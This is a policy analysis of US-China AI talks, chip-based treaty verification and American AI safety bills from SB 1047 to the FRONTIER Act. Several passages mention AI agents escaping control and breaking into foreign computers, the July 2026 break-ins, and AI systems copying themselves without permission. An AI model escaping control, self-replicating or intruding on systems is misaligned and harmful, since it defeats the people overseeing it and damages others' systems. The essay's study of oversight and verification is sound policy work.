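The United States and China have started to talk about AI safety, but they have not negotiated a treaty. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" without accepting any limit on what their developers may build.

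The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the US-China AI dialogue. They had held a first session by the time of the announcement and planned another before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents beyond human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

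Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not define what counts as an incident for the US-China incident channel. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

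Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he was referring to AI in general.

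Bessent's wording leaves room for disagreement. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers first to "any military decisions" and later to launching a "major military operation". Under the second, a general could approve an attack and let software choose every target. A written text might have settled the question. In November 2024, the White House published a narrower understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

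Trump went further on 20 November and announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain, when they would be ready or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

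### Which enforcement devices are present

None of the three devices supports these arrangements. They have no participation threshold because there is no treaty to bring into force, and a promise between two countries leaves out every other country with capable developers.

The United States restricts trade with China by limiting the chips it can buy. A new American rule tightening those limits took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). But Washington imposes these limits to preserve its lead, and it has not offered to lift them if China adopts safety rules. Limits that apply whatever China does give it no reason to adopt those rules. Washington could turn the limits into something like Nordhaus's club by selling more chips to countries that accept inspections. That offer may be losing value,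 because Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy while they try to build their own.

There is also no verification. The incident channel relies on each government to report accidents in its own country, and the US government could hardly have warned China of an attack like the one on Hugging Face before OpenAI knew about it.

Even without enforcement, the channel could be useful when an accident crosses a border. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into Chinese computers, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was not a deliberate attack, and Beijing would want the same if the roles were reversed. Each government has much less reason to report an accident that stayed within its borders, because the report would reveal a weakness and perhaps a new capability.

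The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role and called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone.

### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verifying compliance with AI rules start with chips, because inspectors can't detect AI development by sampling the air. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and large data centres use so much power that satellites and electricity records can reveal them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect snapshots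 from a random sample of chips and compare them with the developer's record of the training run, repeating small parts of the run to check that the record was genuine.

Inspectors can detect cheating by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a banned training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all the misused ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But if the country never registered those 10,000 chips, the inspectors will miss them however many registered chips they check. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Foreigners would find it even harder to count the chips that China makes itself, unless inspectors could enter its factories.

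In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere describe a more complete system with six layers: security features built into chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. To cheat, a country would have to defeat several layers at once. However, engineers have yet to build much of this equipment or test whether a determined government could defeat it.

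No one has yet solved the problem of checking what chips are being used for without exposing company or military secrets. A data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and a country may refuse any inspection thorough enough to tell the two uses apart. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given ability, so a limit based on computing power will miss a growing number of dangerous models unless negotiators keep lowering it.

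Countries would have to catch violations of an AI treaty sooner than violations of the CFC ban. A factory that makes a banned chemical does no further damage once it closes, but the owner of a finished AI model can copy it to another site in hours. If inspectors visit once a year and a training run takes three months, the model may be finished before they arrive. An AI treaty would therefore need something closer to continuous monitoring.

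American and Chinese researchers have done some of the preparatory work. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a glossary of AI terms by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that gives parallel American and Chinese definitions. It also describes a 2024 meeting in Beijing where scientists from both countries agreed on "red lines", such as AI systems copying themselves without permission. Negotiators could use the glossary and the red lines to define an incident or a breach, but the United States has no established process for adopting the glossary's definitions in government standards.

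Chip inspections would do little to verify the understanding on military decisions. Whether a person must approve a strike depends on software and orders that an army can change within minutes and would not show a rival. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions humans must make. An officer who approved hundreds of recommendations an hour, without time to examine any, would still count as a human involved in the decision.

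## Which American AI bills became law, and why

American legislatures can bind developers at home without any foreign government's agreement, but most AI bills still fail. State legislators introduced 1,134 of them in 2025 and enacted 131, about 12 per cent. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports this count, which comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group.

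Public support explains little about which bills survived, because it was high for nearly all of them. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The bills differed far more in what they required and who opposed them than in how much public support they had.

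### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

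Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal liability for false statements with civil liability, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Both chambers passed it easily, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

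Newsom could not be sure what voters thought of SB 1047. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran three polls that summer and found between 59 and 70 per cent of Californians in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll in which respondents were told that start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines; 28 per cent were then in favour and 46 per cent against. Both results probably reflect the wording of the questions more than views on the bill, which few respondents had read. Newsom therefore had little reason to fear from the polls that a veto would lose him many votes.

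In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, even though smaller models could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which also covers only frontier models and puts most of its duties on the biggest developers. So the focus on large models can't have been a decisive objection on its own.

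The duties had changed much more than the coverage. SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't ban the release of dangerous models or include a shutdown requirement. A draft from the summer of 2025 would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement too. He also based the bill on a report by experts Newsom had appointed after the veto, which made the bill awkward for Newsom to reject.

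Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and pointed out that it would formalise what many frontier developers already did. Some trade groups still opposed it, but the largest developers did not fight it the way they had fought SB 1047.

These two bills make an unusually good comparison because they had the same author, the same governor and a legislature controlled by the same party. But both the text and the circumstances had changed by September 2025. The US Senate had refused to stop states from regulating AI, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models had begun, so the big developers were already preparing similar documents for EU regulators. We therefore can't know whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 in 2024.

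### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's governors can refuse to sign a bill until legislators promise to amend it, and Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to replace much of the text with language from SB 53. Her changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. The law kept a few provisions stricter than SB 53, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

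Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026. The bill borrowed from the California and New York laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), and added the safety audits that Wiener had given up in California. By then, developers were already writing safety frameworks for other governments. The earlier laws may have made the Illinois audits easier to accept, because paying an auditor to check an existing document is a smaller demand than having to write the document, have it audited and build a shutdown system all at once.

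The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, a problem addressed by SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. Under its 2025 version, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm. That protection would have given developers a reason to take part, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. The process for validating AI auditors that California enacted in autumn 2026 rests on the same basic idea of government oversight of private auditors.

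Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia is also looking for a way to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure.

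Connecticut's SB 5 concerns how people use AI more than how companies build it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes its safeguards for AI in employment, consumer systems and platforms for young people. Governor Ned Lamont had resisted broader bills in 2024 and 2025, and neither passed the state House. CCIA opposed SB 5 at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Lamont to veto it in May, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

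The Los Angeles Times found that legislators in other states also proposed narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed ones that would have imposed broad duties on developers, such as responsibility for bias.

Colorado adopted a broad AI Act in 2024 but later retreated from it. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court. Before any judge ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement focused on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

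### The 99–1 vote

While states were writing these laws, some Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the moratorium in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, proposed the amendment to remove it (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*).

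That margin exaggerates the opposition. Blackburn had agreed a five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by defending it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. He said in September that the idea was "not at all dead", and House leaders tried unsuccessfully to attach a version to the annual defence bill that winter. Blackburn was also willing to support pre-emption. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a bill she led the following March that combined it with protections for children, artists and conservative speech.

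The vote nevertheless showed that a Republican Senate would not simply stop the states from regulating AI. But defeating a deregulatory measure is much easier than passing a regulatory one, so the same senators might not pass a safety law. Senators can vote to keep state laws without agreeing on which laws they want. Suppose 20 senators care about protecting children, 20 about the powers of the states and 20 about catastrophic accidents. All 60 would vote against a moratorium. A bill on testing frontier models would start with the support of only the last 20, and its sponsors would have to win over the others one provision at a time.

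Opponents of the moratorium also needed to win in only one chamber. Because a win would leave the law unchanged, no company faced a new cost that would give it a new reason to lobby against them. Companies have these advantages when they oppose a new safety law.

### An order aimed at the states

In December 2025, Trump used Executive Order 14365 to direct the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

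The order did not stop other states from introducing AI bills. Legislators introduced more in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Los Angeles Times. But some Republican leaders cited the order when they blocked bills, so it probably mattered most where Republicans were in charge. The newspaper reported in June that the White House had given no sign of carrying out its threats, although the Justice Department had by then joined the fight against Colorado's law.

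Alan Butler, EPIC's director, argues that a president has no authority to abolish state laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a judge must then find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal regulation would pre-empt laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law.

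In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Lennett reports that the framework also called for protecting children and limiting energy costs, and opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Under the framework, states would have kept their general consumer laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

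CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-empting state AI laws with one national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Some $561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, was extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute, and it does not count any harm those laws prevent.

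### Trading state laws for a federal one

The first serious bipartisan attempt at a bargain came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans and undergo reviews by licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

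Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO union federation, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge attacked its pre-emption clause. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project as saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft was no basis for productive dialogue.

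Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft. The bills on research and education went to other committees, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Its duties grow with the size of the developer. The table below follows the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers in each tier must also meet the duties listed for the tiers above it.

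| Tier | Who falls into it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | publish a transparency report by release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending within 36 months | publish and follow a safety framework; yearly independent audit; register |
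| Very large | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies belong in the top tier. It also welcomes the absence of a revenue minimum in the lowest tier, because the June draft would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. The FRONTIER Act closes only part of that gap, since a start-up that spent $5 billion on AI but earned nothing would have to publish transparency reports and disclose incidents but would not need a framework or an audit.

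The bill goes well beyond any of the state laws by letting the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so a suspension could run for about four and a half months before the secretary had to make a fresh finding. But *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) makes this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds, so nobody else in the federal government could do so if the secretary chose not to act.

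The standard that verifiers would apply is also less strict than it may sound, because a developer has to reduce catastrophic risk only until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. For example, using invented figures, a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage has an expected damage of $100 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $500 billion.

### What states would have given up

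The July bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the intended targets in its summary. The clause had no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

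The bill's preemption of state laws also had no delayed start. Large developers would have had a year to publish their federal frameworks, and outside verifiers could have begun work only after the government had written rules and licensed them. During that time, states might have been unable to enforce their laws. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, praised the bill but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

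In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for the June draft, Trahan and Obernolte presented shared enforcement as a safeguard against a passive federal government, since state attorneys general could also enforce the national standard. The July bill kept that role but limited it. A state could not sue a developer for breaching the verification rules while the federal attorney general had a case under way over the same violations, and a later federal case would suspend the state's. A federal attorney general friendly to the industry could therefore file a weak case, settle it cheaply and leave the states with nothing to pursue.

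The July bill was better received than the June draft. Public Knowledge changed sides because the narrower pre-emption clause met its main objection, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected to the remaining pre-emption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations, although the June draft had included whistleblower protections.

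### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues write that her new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

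The change makes sense for a Democrat who expects to be in the majority. In July she needed Republican votes to get a bill through a Republican House, and Republicans and the industry wanted pre-emption in return. If Democrats hold the majority from January, she can win a House vote without support from Republicans or the industry.

Getting past the Senate and the president may become harder, though, because companies would gain much less. Suppose four states each have a law that costs a developer 3 units to follow, or 12 in total. A single federal law that costs 8 and replaces them all saves the developer 4. If the federal law is a floor and each state keeps extra requirements costing 1, the total is 12 again and the developer saves nothing. The developer might still prefer the floor if it discouraged more states from writing their own laws, but would have no strong reason to lobby for it.

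Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, said in May that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because state laws multiply. But each new state law also gives developers a stronger reason to want one national rule. At the panel Keith covered, Schruers said that pre-emption was not an end in itself and that the real question was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach". A federal floor would not create one, because states could still set stricter rules.

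### What the successful bills had in common

The table sets the state bills beside the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Bill | Main duties in the last version | Earlier American law to copy | Executive's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | no release at unreasonable risk; shutdown ability; yearly audits | none | Newsom objected to its focus on large models | vetoed, 2024 |
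| California SB 53 | publish and follow a framework; report incidents | none | Newsom's advisers had recommended similar duties | signed, 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | similar to SB 53, with faster reports | SB 53 | Hochul demanded weaker duties | signed, 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | framework, incident reports and audits | SB 53 and RAISE | Governor JB Pritzker accepted it | became law, 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | safeguards for AI at work, in consumer systems and for young users | Colorado's 2024 act | Lamont had resisted broader bills | signed, 2026 |
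| FRONTIER Act, July | audits, verification and emergency orders; displaces state frontier laws | all three frontier laws | Trump opposes broad limits | not passed |

Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all four states, so party control may explain why these states acted before others, but it can't explain which of their bills passed. SB 53 passed without an earlier American law to copy, so a precedent was not essential, though SB 53 clearly shaped what New York and Illinois did next.

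The strictness of a bill and the governor's position on it fit the outcomes best, but the two are hard to separate. Every bill that a governor thought too demanding either failed or came back weaker. Legislators also anticipate vetoes, so governors influenced the text of bills they never vetoed. Wiener probably would not have removed so much from his second bill if Newsom had signed the first.

Industry opposition mattered less in Connecticut than it had in California in 2024. In Connecticut, the trade group CCIA sent a routine letter asking for a veto and didn't get one. That letter was easier to ignore than the campaign by OpenAI, Google and Meta in California, where much of the industry is based. Connecticut's SB 5 also put less of its burden on the companies that train frontier models than the California bill did.

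Six bills are too few to measure any of these influences, and they are not a random sample. Bills that died in committee with little coverage may also have had public support.

### Did demand raise the standard?

Public demand may have forced governments to require more of AI companies, or bills may have passed once they required little more than the leading companies already did. If public demand drove the laws, we would expect them to contain duties that the companies had not adopted voluntarily, and bills to get tougher as public concern grows. If bills passed because they required little that was new, we would expect legislators to have dropped whatever went beyond existing practice before a governor signed them.

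The laws passed in 2025 fit the second reading. Sixteen AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and the largest American developers had done so before SB 53 required it. The provisions that would have changed their behaviour most were the release bans in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. Neither ban became law, and nor did the audits Wiener proposed. The surge in public attention in autumn 2026 cannot explain the 2025 laws, because they passed before it.

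Illinois is harder to fit into that account. SB 315 made safety audits a legal duty, which went further than the outside testing that frontier developers had already allowed on some models. It passed four months before six companies promised to hire auditors in the White House accord. The break-ins of July 2026 can't have prompted it. Demand that built up slowly may have played a part. The example of other states may have too, since adding one duty to a text that two governors had already accepted carries less political risk than drafting a new one.

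The FRONTIER Act also became stricter between June and November, which fits the first reading, and some of that change may have been a response to voters. But the simplest explanation for the floor is that the election changed who would control the House. Congress has not passed any version of the bill.

Existing company practice therefore seems to have limited what governors would sign in 2025, though they went somewhat further in 2026. The earlier laws can still be useful because a company can't lawfully drop a framework that SB 53 requires, as it could a voluntary one, when a competitor gets ahead. Companies that already pay for safety can also benefit when their rivals must pay too. Anthropic's support for SB 53 therefore doesn't by itself show that the law was weak. Anthropic might be expected to support the law if it cost the company little, but also if it reduced free-riding by others.

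Public demand may have had more influence on whether states acted at all. Newsom could have simply vetoed SB 1047, but in his veto message he promised to work on another bill. A governor who saw no public interest in the subject would have had less reason to make that promise.

### The Congress that meets in January

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, used the contest for Senate leader to demand a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". In a letter of 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026) asked for strong third-party evaluation, clear accountability rules and consideration of a ban on recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election. Chuck Schumer won the leadership on 1 December, and his spokeswoman has promised comprehensive legislation.

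When Schumer last led a Democratic majority in the Senate, he organised nine closed meetings on AI, with technology executives prominent among the guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) note in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data all failed despite support in both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had urged him to hold public hearings, think secrecy contributed because neither the press nor the public could see what was at stake. Republicans also controlled the House for much of that period, which would have made any bill hard to pass however he ran the meetings.

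Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, who lost to Schumer, supported a joint one. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel that would take work away from them, according to Lau and colleagues. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that moving AI out of the existing committees "makes no sense". But even though he was behind the moratorium, he also hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

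The competing bills would create different systems. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers licensed by the government. The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would send models to the National Security Agency before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model and could extend that by 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a staff shortage could allow models to be released without a completed review.

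The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar goes furthest. Crowell & Moring say it would pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up an agency to protect the public, and ban the release of superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, wants developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Wiener, who will join the House in January, put the same requirement into SB 1047. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were already pressing party leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill.

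The executive order Trump signed on 2 June shows what he would readily accept. It lets developers give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days, but it rules out compulsory licensing or approval. Gottheimer's bill and the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would both go beyond those limits. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats could look for overlap with the White House framework, for example on children and electricity costs. A law limited to those subjects could pass with the president's support without changing the rules for frontier developers.

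At the panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia, Schruers and Butler disagreed about pre-emption, but none of them predicted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. State legislatures may act sooner, because Democrats won full control of the legislature and governorship in six more states in November, and state bills don't need Trump's signature.

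## What evidence can separate the conditions

If one of the six states that came under full Democratic control in November passes a frontier safety law in 2027, several explanations will fit. The July break-ins, the rise in salience, companies' own calls for rules and the change of party control all happened within about five months, so their effects will be hard to tell apart, a problem researchers call confounding.

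Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if one makes it more likely than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Democratic state has a 40 per cent chance of passing a law whether salience or party control drives legislation. A new law there would not favour either explanation. Now suppose a Republican state passes a law, which had a 20 per cent chance of happening if salience drives legislation and a 4 per cent chance if party control does. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now give salience a probability of 20/(20 + 4), or 83 per cent. The most informative cases are those in which one possible cause was present and the other was absent.

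| Condition | Expected if it matters | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk awareness | demand for strict rules rises after people learn of a danger | belief in the danger rises and demand doesn't |
| Salience | equally popular bills do better when voters are paying attention | attention makes no difference to which bills pass |
| Responsive institutions | the same majority succeeds more often where officials fear voters or citizens can vote directly | outcomes don't vary with either |
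| Enforcement | companies change their conduct once a penalty becomes likely | covered and exempt companies behave alike |
| Rivals' matching | a government changes its rules, or voters their support, after a rival does | both follow domestic politics whatever rivals do |

One negative result would seldom rule out a condition, because a condition may work only in combination with others. For example, salience may have no effect if the governor is certain to veto. Evidence that a government ignores its rivals would not disprove free-riding either, since the countries in the earlier ten-country example ignored one another and still did far too little.

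### Data centres and frontier models

Restrictions on data centres are the most useful contrast with frontier safety rules, because both have wide support but very different records. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) polled 1,000 likely voters in Georgia in October. Nearly 70 per cent wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, and 61 per cent opposed building more data centres. If only the share of supporters mattered, AI regulation should have done at least as well as data-centre restrictions.

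Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41 local measures counted in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), while most AI bills in legislatures failed. Other trackers count up to 47 measures, perhaps partly because some places voted on several questions. The 18 Ohio communities that voted account for 21 measures because Wilmington voted on four parcels of land separately.

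The Ohio figures below are unofficial results from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The Joliet figure comes from Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and the Harwood result comes from Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

| Place | Measure | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | noise limits; developers seeking tax incentives must post a bond | 87% |
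| Granville, Ohio | ban on building data centres | 82% |
| Trenton, Ohio | ban above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Joliet, Illinois | restrictions on data centres | nearly 80% |
| Urbana, Ohio | ban above 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
| Oregon, Ohio | ban above 25 megawatts | 61% |
| Grove City, Ohio | citywide vote on very large developments | 54.6% |
| Sprigg, Ohio | zoning review of "higher-impact development" | 53% |
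| Harwood, North Dakota | public hearings before approval of large industrial projects | rejected |

This contrast fits the free-riding account. Suppose avoiding noise and water use is worth 5 to a town's residents, and a ban would cost them 3 in lost tax revenue. They get the whole benefit, so they vote for the ban. Now suppose a frontier safety law costs a state 3 and is worth 50 to the country. A state with 2 per cent of the population gets only 1 of that 50, so it doesn't pass the law, while California, with about 12 per cent, gets 6 and does.

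We would therefore expect large states to act first, and the three with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, rank first, fourth and sixth by population. But all three had Democratic governments, while Texas and Florida, which are larger than New York, had Republican governments and no such law.

Towns could free-ride on one another's data-centre bans, because a data centre in one town may draw on the same grid as its neighbours and raise their electricity bills too. This matters less if the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) is right that opinion depends more on the effect on community life than on power bills. But opponents rarely have just one reason. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a large majority of respondents weighed five or more factors.

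### What else differs

Results in some Ohio towns suggest that direct voting mattered as well as local benefits. Wilmington rezoned four parcels next to a proposed data-centre site in February, and at least 79 per cent of voters voted to reverse each decision in November. In Piqua, voters banned large data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Officials and voters chose differently even though the benefits of refusing were equally local for both.

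The same division appears across the country. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, analysed transcripts of 1,707 local government meetings that discussed data centres. Positive remarks led negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points when only officials spoke, but negative remarks led by about 60 points when more than three-quarters of the discussion came from the public. Residents who attend meetings are probably angrier than those who stay at home. The researchers also used a language model to classify the remarks, and its labels for tone matched theirs only 76 per cent of the time, although most of its errors involved neutral remarks and it rarely labelled support as opposition.

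To separate the effect of local benefits from that of direct voting, researchers would need a popular vote on a rule that benefits everyone. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) describes the data-centre measures as the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. If a state held a referendum on safety audits for frontier developers and 75 per cent voted yes, legislatures would look like the main obstacle. A defeat would suggest voters place little value on a benefit they share with the whole world.

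Visibility may also have helped. All 11 Ohio measures that banned some or all data centres received 61 to 82 per cent of the vote. The three that added a review or a public vote received 53 to 60 per cent, and Harwood's proposal for hearings was the one clear defeat nationally. Frontier safety laws consist mostly of procedures like these. However, four small communities are weak evidence, and their measures also covered other large developments.

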